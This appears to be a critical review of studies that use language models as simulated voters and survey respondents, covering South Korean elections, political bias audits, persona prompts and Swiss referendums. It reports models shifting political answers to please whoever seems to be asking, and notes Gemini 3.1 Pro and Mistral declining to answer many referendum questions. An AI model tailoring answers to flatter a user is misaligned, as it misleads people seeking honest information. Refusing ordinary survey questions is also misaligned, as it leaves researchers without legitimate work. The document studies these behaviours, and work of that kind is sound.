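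Qwen3 predicted the right winner in all three presidential elections, which a 50–50 forecast can't do. But most of the drop in error from 36.8 to 7.1 points could have come from any change that stopped the model from predicting landslides. Kang also lists the final pre-election polls, which had an average error of 6.1 points and got all five winners right.

Telling each agent to be fair doesn't guarantee an even split either. Each must choose one candidate, and thousands of agents applying the same criteria to the same two people may well make the same choice. The 2017 election followed the removal of a conservative president, Park Geun-hye, over a corruption scandal. Moderate agents had instructions to consider scandals, and 95% of Qwen3's and 91% of EXAONE's voted for the progressive Moon Jae-in, whereas most real moderates voted for someone else.

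### Opposite leans on the same ballot

For the 2025 election, the same prompt produced different winners in the two models. Qwen3 gave the progressive Lee 61.3% and the conservative Kim Moon-soo 38.7%, while EXAONE gave Lee 41.6% and Kim 58.4%. Lee actually won 54.5% of the two-candidate vote, so Qwen3 overstated his share by about 7 points and EXAONE understated it by about 13.

Kang takes this as a sign that models inherit different political leanings from their training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because EXAONE's moderates voted 96% progressive on the 2025 ballot with the demographics-only prompt and 32% progressive with the full one. EXAONE also isn't consistently more conservative than Qwen3. With the full prompt, its moderates were less progressive than Qwen3's in all three presidential elections but more progressive in both parliamentary ones. The lean seems to depend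 on the combination of model, prompt and ballot, so measuring it in one election may not help much in predicting it in the next.

### Muted regions and a muted gender gap

The simulations favour the right party in each South Korean region, but too weakly. Averaged over all four models, the parliamentary simulations gave the Democratic Party 29 to 32 points too little in South Jeolla, in the southwest, and the conservatives 25 to 28 points too little in Daegu, in the southeast. Because the southeast has more voters, these errors would tilt the national result toward the progressives. Kang argues that they explain why the simulation looks tilted toward the conservatives nationally, but that tilt must come from somewhere else.

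Kang's setup of the agents probably explains much of the muting. In the academic survey, 56% of respondents in Jeolla were progressive and 28% moderate. After Kang relabelled some partisans to match the national figures, only 36% of the Jeolla agents were progressive and 50% were moderate. If partisans are loyal and moderates split evenly, progressives get 61% of the vote. South Jeolla actually voted 86% progressive in the 2022 presidential election, and agents with this mix could match that only if every moderate voted progressive. In Gyeongsang, the same assumptions give conservatives 56%, compared with their actual 72% in North Gyeongsang. Many moderates in these places clearly aren't swing voters, but the prompt describes them as if they were.

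Simulating the 2024 election district by district didn't solve this. When Kang gave Qwen3 the real candidates in 244 districts, the model put the Democratic Party ahead by 124 seats to 118, whereas its national simulation had wrongly put the conservatives first. The real result was 155 to 86. The simulation picked the right winner in 68% of the districts, compared with about 64% for predicting a Democratic win in every district. It was right in every district in strongholds such as North Gyeongsang and Gwangju, but in only 18% of those in South Chungcheong, a swing province.

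South Korea also has newer political divisions by age and gender, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes. In the 2022 exit poll, Yoon Suk Yeol's vote share was 24.9 points higher among men in their twenties than among women of the same age. In the Qwen3 and EXAONE simulations, the gap was only 6 to 7 points.

Kang nevertheless reports correlations of 0.92 and 0.93 between the simulated and real votes of different age and sex groups in that election. A correlation measures whether the highs and lows fall in the same places, and it doesn't change if every gap shrinks to a quarter of its real size. High correlations were also fairly easy to achieve here, because they seem to cover 12 groups and three candidates, one of whom won about 2% of the vote. A simulation that gives that candidate almost no votes in every group gets a third of the points nearly right.

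Other simulations have had the opposite fault. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) cites an analysis in which simulated voters overstated differences by gender, age and education, even as the overall forecast improved. The difference may come from how Dynamo-K assigns political views. An agent's sex affects its orientation through survey answers pooled over two decades, which would dilute a recent split between young men and women. The prompt then tells the agent to vote by its orientation, which leaves little room for sex to affect the vote in any other way.

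### Third candidates

In the 2017 simulation with Qwen3, the two leading candidates took 98.6% of the vote. They really took 65.1%. Political scientists often summarise this kind of concentration with the effective number of parties (or candidates):

N = 1 / Σ q²

Here q is each candidate's share of the vote. Two candidates with equal shares give N = 2, and N falls toward 1 as one of them pulls ahead. N is about 3.6 for the real 2017 election and 1.7 for the simulation.

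Kang looked for the cause in what the agents wrote about the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo, who won 21.4% of the actual vote. EXAONE's agents mentioned Ahn in only 0.7% of cases, but 97% of those who mentioned him voted for him. Qwen3's agents mentioned him in 10.6% of cases, and only 7% of those voted for him. Kang concludes that EXAONE forgets about Ahn, while Qwen3 considers and rejects him. This is a reasonable guess, but the agents write only two or three sentences, and EXAONE's agents may name only the candidate they are about to choose. In that case, the missing name doesn't show that the model forgot Ahn.

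DeepSeek-R1 came closest, giving Ahn 9.2%, and Kang suggests that its longer reasoning helped. On the 2025 ballot, however, the same model greatly overestimated a third candidate. Lee Jun-seok won 8.3% of the actual vote, but when Kang added him to the simulated ballot, Llama gave him 13.8%, EXAONE 25.0% and DeepSeek 31.8%. Most of DeepSeek's votes for him came from Lee Jae-myung, whose share dropped from 63.7% to 33.2%, putting Kim in first place. All three models overestimated Lee Jun-seok's share, although Kang calls this another collapse of third candidates. Because the models don't reliably underestimate third candidates, a general instruction to take them more seriously would have made the 2025 simulation less accurate.

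### Rewriting the 2017 campaign

The rewrite, which put Ahn first on the list and presented a three-way race, raised his share from 0.9% to 18.8%. Most of that gain came from Moon, who fell from 71.2% to 52.7%, still well above his actual 41.1%. The effective number of candidates rose to 2.6. Kang reports that the error fell from 13.3 to 5.1 points, but the lower figure again leaves out a candidate who got no simulated votes. That candidate, the conservative Yoo Seong-min, had 0.5% before the rewrite and won 6.8% in the real election. Including him raises the error to 5.4 points.

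Some of Ahn's gain may have come from his move to first place on the list. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the order of survey answers for a small model and found that its average answers moved toward the options at the end by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models drift toward options near the start as the list gets longer. The direction of the effect seems to vary, so we can't tell whether the move helped Ahn.

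Shuffling the list for each agent would remove the problem. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulated elections for seven countries, including South Korea. It also hid the parties' names, which makes it harder for a model to reproduce the real result from its training data. None of the four models put the right South Korean party first. Two still came very close on the effective number of parties (3.07 and 2.97, against a real 3.10), which measures how votes are spread across parties regardless of which party gets which share.

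Kang stresses that the rewrite used only information that was public before election day. But a campaign produces many public facts, and Kang chose which ones to emphasise after seeing that Ahn's share was 20 points too low. If the first rewrite had lifted Ahn to 40%, toning the prompt down would have been natural. An analyst forecasting an upcoming election has no result to check the prompt against. Both the 2017 and 2025 elections had a third candidate with a national following, but describing the race as three-way was right in 2017 and would have been badly wrong in 2025.

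*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) shows that a few decisions about how to set up simulated respondents can change the results substantially, and that a setup that reproduces one feature of the human data well can fail completely on another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that matching human data in one setting gives no statistical guarantee of matching it in the next.

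Another problem with testing on past elections is that the model may already know the results. According to *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a high score on past events can reflect memorised outcomes instead of skill. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) finds that telling a model to ignore an outcome is a poor substitute for using one that has never seen it.

### Averaging the models

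Averaging a model that is too progressive with one that is too conservative should reduce the error. For the 2025 election, the average of Qwen3 and EXAONE gives Lee 51.5% and Kim 48.6%. Kang describes this as within 2.1 points of the result, which is true of Lee's share, but Kim's is 7.4 points too high.

Averaging the four models' estimates gives a mean error of 6.1 points across the five elections, slightly better than Qwen3 alone, and gets four of the five winners right. The average was off by only 1.3 points in 2024, when the models' errors mostly cancelled out, but by 11.7 points in 2017, because all four models gave Ahn far too small a share of the vote.

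The 2017 pattern is probably the more typical one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer opinion questions as people from 12 countries, and 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six.

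Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, put this in terms that a pollster can use. They say that a model is worth r respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as a survey of r randomly chosen people. If two models are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, the best average of the two is worth

2 / (1 + ρ)

times as much as either alone. Uncorrelated errors double the value. A correlation of 0.77 adds only 13%. Across 961 questions from older surveys, the best single model was worth 23 respondents, and the best combination of sixteen models was worth 25.

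Showing a model real answers helped more than adding other models. On a set of weekly American polls, adding twelve models to the strongest one raised it from the equivalent of 31 respondents to 33, while showing it the real results of three other questions from the same survey raised it to 38 or 39. So the opposite errors of Kang's two models in 2025 look like luck, and an analyst couldn't have known beforehand that they would cancel.

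### Reweighting the agents

Kang also uses real election results to correct the simulation. The method leaves every agent's vote alone and changes how much it counts. Each agent gets a weight

w ∝ exp(β₁(m, o) + β₂(o, s))

where m is the model, o the agent's orientation and s its province. The first term can correct a model whose moderates, say, are too progressive everywhere, by making them count for less. The second can give more weight to progressives in Jeolla. An agent whose two terms add up to 0.2 counts about 22% more than one whose terms add up to zero, and Kang then rescales the weights so that they still sum to 5,000. With four models, three orientations and 17 provinces there are 63 numbers to learn. Kang chooses them to minimise the squared errors in past vote shares, with a penalty that keeps them small.

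To test the method, Kang learned the weights from four elections, applied them to the fifth, and repeated this until each election had been the fifth once. These are the errors in points:

| Election left out | Plain average of four models | Reweighted average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 presidential | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| 2020 parliamentary | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 2022 presidential | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 parliamentary | 1.3 | 4.8 |
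| 2025 presidential | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The mean error falls only from 6.1 to 5.8, and the number of correctly predicted winners falls from four to three. The 50–50 forecast has a slightly lower mean error than either, at about 5.5. Reweighting couldn't help in 2017 because so few agents had voted for Ahn that no sensible set of weights could raise his share to a fifth.

Even the small gain is doubtful. Kang tried seven strengths for the penalty and kept the one with the lowest error in this same test, which biases the reported error downward. Kang also ran a check on the 2020 election, where reweighting had helped most, by shuffling the results among the training elections and refitting the weights 100 times. The error with the true results fell at the 56th percentile of the errors with shuffled results, so training on the true results apparently worked no better than training on shuffled ones.

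Similar corrections can work. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for five others. This reduced the mean error in those five countries from 0.194 to 0.129, on a scale where 1 is the whole population, while corrections taken from unrelated questions increased it. The method worked because much of the error on a given question was the same from country to country. In the South Korean simulations, however, the errors change direction from one election to the next, and there are only five elections to learn from.

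Kang kept the 2022 elections for provincial governors and big-city mayors out of the training. The conservatives won them by 54% to 44% and took 12 of the 17 posts. Reweighting reduced the average error per party from 2.29 points to 1.57, but both the plain and the reweighted average got 12 of the 17 contests right and named the wrong winning party. If "winning party" means the party with the most votes, the errors for the two main parties must add up to at least 10 points, and the average errors are this low only because they include many tiny parties. Kang writes in the abstract that the simulation correctly identified the dominant party, but this is true only of EXAONE and DeepSeek on their own, not of Qwen3, Llama or either combination.

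This wasn't a forecast, either, because the training elections included those of 2024 and 2025. The local elections of June 3, 2026, which Kang lists as future work, offered a chance to make one. The Democratic Party won most of the contests but lost the race for mayor of Seoul, according to Stanford FSI's *AFP Quotes Gi-Wook Shin on South Korea's June 2026 Local Election Outcomes*. All four of Kang's models predate the vote, so a prediction published beforehand, with the prompt and the weights fixed, would have tested the corrections without hindsight.

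## Questionnaires and referendums: what a default prompt implies

When a prompt says little about a voter's politics, the model's political leaning may determine the vote, as it seems to have done for South Korea's moderate agents. Researchers usually measure that leaning by giving a model a political questionnaire with a default prompt and comparing its answers with those of real people. Most such studies place chatbots left of centre. But models also tend to give users the answers they want to hear, which is known as sycophancy, so the results may depend on who appears to be asking.

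### Changing only who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this on six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used 62 agree-or-disagree statements from the Political Compass Test, an online quiz; 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types; and about 1,550 questions from Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021, which also record how Democrats and Republicans answered.

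Under the default prompt, all six models leaned left on all three sets. On the Political Compass Test, which the researchers scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), the models' averages ranged from −1.23 to −0.42. A tendency to agree with statements can't explain this, because 36 of the statements are right-wing and only 20 are left-wing. A model that mildly agreed with everything would have scored about +0.26.

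The researchers then took the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, and put a sentence before each question to introduce the person asking. One was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Others introduced a progressive Democrat, a university researcher who audits AI, or a researcher at a progressive or conservative think tank. The questions and answer options stayed the same. Including the default prompt, each of the six models was given six versions of 587 questions. Together with the first round, this produced 30,990 responses.

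| Who is asking | Survey questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
| --- | --- |
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of each model's default |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. The think-tank researchers had smaller effects in the expected directions. On the Political Compass Test, the conservative asker moved five of the six models to the right of the midpoint, while GPT-4o stayed on the left at −0.50.

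### How close an answer is to a party

People in the same party give different answers, so "closer to Democrats" needs a definition. Törnberg and Schimmel use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one group's answers into another's.

Suppose a survey asks whether spending on some programme is too low, about right or too high. Democrats split 60–30–10 over the three options and Republicans split 10–30–60. A model answers "too low", which counts as 100–0–0. To match the Democrats, 30% of its answers would have to move one step and 10% two steps. To match the Republicans, 30% would have to move one step and 60% two steps:

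Distance to Democrats = 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5

Distance to Republicans = 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5

The largest possible distance is two steps, so dividing each distance by 2 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.75 from the Republicans. If it had answered "about right", it would have been 0.35 from each.

A single answer can't perfectly match a group whose members disagree. "Too low" is the closest the model can get to these Democrats' views, so if it gives that answer by default, it can't get any closer when the asker is progressive.

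This ceiling affects one of the paper's main claims, that models moved about eight times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one. By default, the models were already closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions, so only 23–30% could change sides for a progressive. The progressive asker raised the share by 10–17 points, roughly half of what was possible. The conservative asker lowered it by 28–62 points, or about two-fifths to four-fifths of what was possible. The models probably do respond more to the conservative, but much of the eightfold difference comes from where they started.

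### Does the model imagine an academic?

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the default prompt isn't neutral either. A bare multiple-choice question looks like part of an academic study, so the model infers that the asker is an academic who would like a Democratic-leaning answer, and gives one.

On the 30 most partisan questions, researchers had the models say which answer the asker wanted to hear before giving their own. Under the default prompt, the models named the answer most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11% of the time. The Democratic figure rose to 87% for a progressive asker and fell to 19% for a conservative one. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker, and 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or someone similar. That would also explain why introducing the asker as a university researcher changed so little.

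However, the models rated this imagined asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. It isn't clear why they would predict that a centrist wants the Democratic answer three times out of four. Perhaps a model treats the left-leaning answer as correct and predicts that a researcher wants correct answers. In that case, the model's lean would cause its prediction about the asker, rather than the reverse. Asking the model can't settle this, because the reasons it gives may not match how it produced the answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept this limit and treat the replies only as evidence of how models interpret the prompt.

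They also found that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign of accommodation, because a model with firm left-wing views should resist. But if all the models end up in roughly the same place when a conservative asks, for whatever reason, the ones that started furthest left must move furthest. With only six models, the correlation also narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

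A small follow-up test bears more directly on the imagined academic. The researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing homework for a civics class, or a retiree filling in a survey that came in the mail. These are the average changes in the models' distance from Democrats on the 30 questions:

| Who is asking | Change from the default |
| --- | --- |
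| Progressive Democrat | −0.067 |
| Student | −0.008 |
| Retiree | +0.032 |
| Ordinary American | +0.035 |
| Conservative Republican | +0.469 |

The left lean barely changed when a retiree or an ordinary American was asking, which suggests that it did not come mainly from models adjusting their answers to suit an academic. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since its distance from Democrats rose from 0.172 to 0.315 when the ordinary American was asking. Without GPT-5, the average change for that asker would be 0.013. The test isn't conclusive, because two of the three askers are filling in surveys, and a model may still answer as if a researcher were behind the survey.

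Models also lean left when the questions don't come from a survey. Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions that real people had asked ChatGPT and put them to five other models. Three further models rated the replies, with only modest agreement. They rated most replies neutral, but each of the five models gave more replies rated liberal than conservative, by 7 to 24 percentage points.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that accommodation explains everything. In the study, simulated left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position in arguments with four older open models. Both might oppose a tax increase, for example, one because it burdens workers and the other because the state is overreaching. The models accepted the left-wing users' arguments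 more often, even when users from both sides took part in the same conversation. A model that agreed with whoever was speaking would have treated them alike. Further training on articles from the online encyclopedias Wikipedia or Grokipedia could largely remove or reverse the difference, so at least part of the lean depends on training data.

Together, these studies provide strong evidence that stating a party substantially shifts a model's answers, but much weaker evidence that an imagined academic produces the default lean.

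### Who is asking and who to be

The sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the user, while a persona prompt such as "You are a conservative Republican" gives the model a role to play. Models may not always distinguish the two, since people often begin role-playing instructions with "As a …". Törnberg and Schimmel think it almost certain that part of the effect they report comes from models treating the user's self-description as an instruction to play that role.

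Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, varied the user's identity and opinion separately. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items about policy. In some runs, the prompt described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", without giving the user's opinion. All 13 models moved toward the group's politics. However, the researchers also told the models that they were writing for this user, which rather encourages them to tailor the reply.

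The researchers then gave five of the models a political persona of their own. The persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in the positions the models took, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far information about the user shifted those positions. A model playing a conservative starts further to the right but still adjusts to a progressive user about as much as it would otherwise. Giving simulated voters a persona therefore doesn't protect their answers from hints about who is running the survey.

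The wording of a default prompt can also hint at the asker's politics, even if the prompt doesn't mention an asker. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. As in the other experiments, describing the user as liberal or conservative moved the models in that direction, more than the user's race, gender, age or education did. The researchers also swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", without changing the underlying question. This reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of the pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

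### Models beside legislators, judges and voters

How far left a model seems also depends on the people in the comparison. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with three groups of Americans. The latest list includes GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, as well as much smaller models such as Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts told each model to pretend to be a member of Congress, a Supreme Court justice or a voter, so they count as very short persona prompts. For the voter questions, the researchers also tried leaving out that instruction. Among the 33 models that still answered most questions, agreement between the two sets of answers averaged about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

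On 1,221 bills that Congress has voted on since 2007, the models were spread across most of the space between the two parties. On 1,749 Supreme Court cases, all the models shown were to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, though several were near the centre. The voter comparison used 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 people, and every model was on the Democratic side. The most liberal, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

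The models may look more moderate on court cases because they often can't identify the conservative side, which a short case description seldom makes obvious. The typical model sided with the Republican-appointed and Democratic-appointed justices almost equally often, but random choices would produce a similar result. The models' lean is plain on questions about abortion or gun control, where the two sides are much clearer.

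The lean seems to come largely from instruction tuning. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of three models on the voter questions, on a scale where the average strong Democrat scores about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4. Two of the base models scored near the centre and one was moderately liberal. Tuning moved the models left by 1.0 to 3.4 points, close to the strong Democrats. The base models had given a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and tuning also made the answers more consistent. Since tuning also encourages answers that please users, this result doesn't show whether the models learned a political lean directly or learned to answer as if their users shared it.

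### Moderate on average

The scores below, from the 2022 voter questions, include a case where strong positions cancel out. On each issue, 0 is the position of the average strong Democrat and 1 is that of the average strong Republican. The last row is the simple average of the eight scores.

| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Phi 3.5 MoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | 0.49 | −0.21 |
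| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.43 | 1.13 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.13 | −0.65 |
| Policing | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.19 | 1.45 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Phi 3.5 MoE, a Microsoft model, has almost the same average as the median voter, yet it is to the right of strong Republicans on guns and policing and to the left of strong Democrats on climate and healthcare. Claude 4.5 Haiku has a similar average, but its scores are near the middle on most issues other than immigration. A researcher who checked only whether moderate agents average near the centre would accept both models.

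But Phi is unusual. Across all models and issues, about half the scores are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% are to the right of the average strong Republican. At least on these questions, most models don't have a centrist average to explain.

Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how much each model mixes liberal and conservative answers. They scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1 and calculated the variance, which is 0 if all the answers are on one side and 1 if they split evenly. The models averaged 0.60, compared with 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to an 82–18 split and 0.79 to a 73–27 split. So the models were about as one-sided as strong partisans, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that they resemble moderate voters with offsetting views.

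"Extreme" is also a strong word for these results. The questions allow only two answers, so slight support counts as much as fervent support. With about six questions per issue, a model can get an extreme score by choosing the same side on nearly all of them, even if a finer scale would have shown mild views.

### From a questionnaire to a ballot

Voters in a referendum decide on a particular law, which may call for a different judgment than a questionnaire does. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares the two using Swiss politics. Barmettler gave 66 models the policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He also asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. He dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro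 from the vote analysis because it refused to answer 98% of the time in the main test, which used short official summaries in German.

On the questionnaire, all 66 models were centre-left. Barmettler ranked the six main parties from left to right and correlated this order with how much each model agreed with them. A correlation of −1 means agreement falls steadily from left to right. The eight remaining models averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire but +0.34 on the referendums, where he compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations. None of the eight referendum correlations was individually significant, so the models hadn't become right-wing. Five of them agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. On average, they agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

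Grok and Mistral reached their positions by rejecting most proposals of both kinds. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. This looks more like a tendency to reject change than a political preference. Mistral's votes also varied with the language. It voted yes 17% of the time in German, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

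Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models approve of progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has concrete costs. Left-wing parties tend to favour change, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with them less. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well, but it fits the other six models less well because they voted yes about half the time. The questionnaire also included arguments for and against, while the main test on the ballots, where the models looked more centrist, gave them only a brief summary of each proposal.

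Memorized results may be part of the explanation. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 in which the winning side got no more than 55%. It is hard to see how a model could do that by weighing short summaries, but the results could easily have been in its training data. Barmettler argues that memorization wouldn't explain why the models agree with centrist parties, but it could if those parties were on the winning side more often than the left, as they usually are in Switzerland. He found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release, but two of the models in that check, Llama 4 Maverick and Command A, had only eight such votes each.

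The left lean can persist when models vote on real proposals. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models without a persona to vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. In all three countries, the models agreed more with left-wing and centrist parties than with conservative ones. Most of the models were small and all are now old, among them Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a motion often asks a government to do something without setting out the cost. A general tendency to say yes may also have contributed if left-wing parties supported more of the motions, just as a tendency to say no moved Grok and Mistral away from the Swiss left. A test that could help separate these explanations would give the same current models both parliamentary motions and referendum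 proposals, all dated after the models' release and worded so that "yes" sometimes means keeping things as they are.

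## American survey personas: how partisan statements produce exaggerated attitudes

When a prompt leaves out a person's politics, the model's own political lean can determine the answer. Stating the person's politics solves that problem but can exaggerate their attitudes. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built agents from American survey respondents and found that the agents were more hostile to the other party than the respondents had been. They then removed the political statements from the personas in stages to see which ones caused the extra hostility.

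### From survey answers to sentences

A program turns each respondent's answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies into short statements addressed to the model. One example describes a married, 32-year-old white woman in California with a graduate degree and a high income, who voted for Joe Biden, is a strong Democrat and considers herself slightly liberal. It also lists her job, a few hobbies such as wine tasting, and the problems she thinks are most important.

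The most emphatic statements come from "feeling thermometers", on which respondents rate parties, politicians and groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Anything rated 90 or more is listed as something the agent loves, and anything rated 10 or less as something it hates. The Californian loves Democrats, Biden, scientists and journalists, and hates Donald Trump, the National Rifle Association and Christian fundamentalists. This conversion loses much of the detail in the ratings, since 90 and 100 both become "love" while 89 produces no statement.

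Michailidis and colleagues first removed the love and hate lists, then the party label, and finally the statement about the 2020 vote. Even the shortest persona keeps the person's ideology ("slightly liberal"), demographics, interests and most important problems, so the model can often still infer the party.

### What each removal changed

Before interacting, each agent filled in a questionnaire. The agent rated both parties on the thermometer and said whether each party's members were intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean, with "don't know" as an option. It also said whether it would follow various kinds of people on social media. The model got every question separately, with the whole persona repeated each time.

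Political scientists call the difference in warmth toward the two sides affective polarization. The usual measure is

Warmth gap = rating of own party − rating of other party

| Removed from the persona | Warmth gap | Trait judgments | Preference for following own party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 15 points too large | Almost unanimous for own side and against the other | At its maximum |
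| Love and hate lists | About right | Almost no change | No change |
| Lists and party label | Too small | Less one-sided | Weaker |
| Lists, party label and past vote | Too small | Less one-sided | Weaker still, especially among Democrats |

The lists of partisan statements probably inflate the warmth gap because they restate the thermometer answers in stronger words. Suppose a Democrat rated the Democrats 90 and the Republicans 10, a gap of 80 points. A model prompted with "You love Democrats" and "You hate Republicans" may well answer 100 and 0, a gap of 100. Without the lists, the model can get the average right from the party label and the past vote, though the individual ratings may still be too uniform.

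The agents' judgments of the other party's traits look even less realistic. With the full persona, every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. Real partisans are surely less unanimous, but the original survey has no comparable questions, so nobody can measure the error.

The party label seems to matter most for these judgments and for the choice of whom to follow. But the main experiment removes statements in a fixed order, so it measures the label's effect only after the lists are gone. Removing the label while keeping the lists might have changed little, since a model can easily guess the party of someone who loves Biden and hates Trump.

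In the South Korean simulations, adding each agent's political orientation to the prompt coincided with a large improvement, while here removing political statements helped. The difference probably lies in what the researchers measured. Committed partisans vote for their own side nearly all the time, so a model that treats a party label as decisive will predict their votes well. They vary much more in how they feel about the other side, so treating the label as decisive exaggerates their attitudes. Michailidis and colleagues don't report how the agents would vote, so their results don't show how much removing the label would reduce the accuracy of vote predictions.

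### A segregated network

The agents then use a simulated Twitter. At each step, one agent reads ten posts and can repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. If it reposts, it sees the post author's follower count and short public biography, and decides whether to follow the author.

Each run had 500 agents and 5,000 steps, or about ten turns per agent, and the researchers repeated each setting with ten random seeds. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini gave consistent results, although cost limited the GPT-5.4-mini runs to 200 agents and 2,000 steps.

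To measure segregation, the researchers used the E–I index, which compares external ties (EL), between Democrats and Republicans, with internal ties (IL), within either party:

E–I = (EL − IL) / (EL + IL)

The index equals 2s − 1, where s is the share of ties that cross party lines. It is −1 if nobody follows anyone from the other party and 0 if half of all ties cross party lines.

With full personas, almost no ties crossed party lines, even though the feed in the main experiment deliberately favoured posts from the other party. Removing the lists and the party label produced the largest statistically significant rise in the index. The most partisan agents also lost some of their advantage in getting reposts.

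Removing the same statements only from the public biographies had little effect. Michailidis and colleagues conclude that an agent's instructions about itself matter more than what it learns about others. They are probably right, but agents in that test still wrote their comments using their full personas, so anyone reading a post could often have guessed the author's party.

The result changes how we should read *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), an earlier study that used the same platform. Larooij and Törnberg ran the platform with full personas and got an average index of −0.84, meaning that about 8% of ties crossed party lines. They tried six changes to the platform, such as showing posts in chronological order or hiding follower counts. The most effective change, promoting empathetic and well-reasoned posts, raised the index only to −0.74, or 13% cross-party ties,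 and one of the five runs of the unchanged platform had also reached that level. They suggested that the segregation might be rooted in the architecture of social media, but warned that their findings were only a starting point.

The newer study kept the platform the same and deleted a few sentences from the personas, which made a far larger difference than the six changes had. The failure of those changes may therefore reflect the agents more than social media, since an agent instructed to hate the other party is not a promising subject for testing whether a better feed brings people together.

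### Comparison with real Twitter users

Two studies of Twitter provide benchmarks. Among American state legislators, 21.5% of connections crossed party lines. Among users who followed politicians during the 2012 elections, the cross-party follow rate was 33% for liberals and 20% for conservatives.

In the simulation, Republican agents came close to the 21.5% figure once the lists and party label were removed. Democratic agents did so only after the past vote was removed too, and by then the warmth gap was already too small. Michailidis and colleagues describe the network as moving toward "almost full integration", but if 21.5% of ties cross party lines, the index is −0.57, which is closer to complete segregation than to an even mix.

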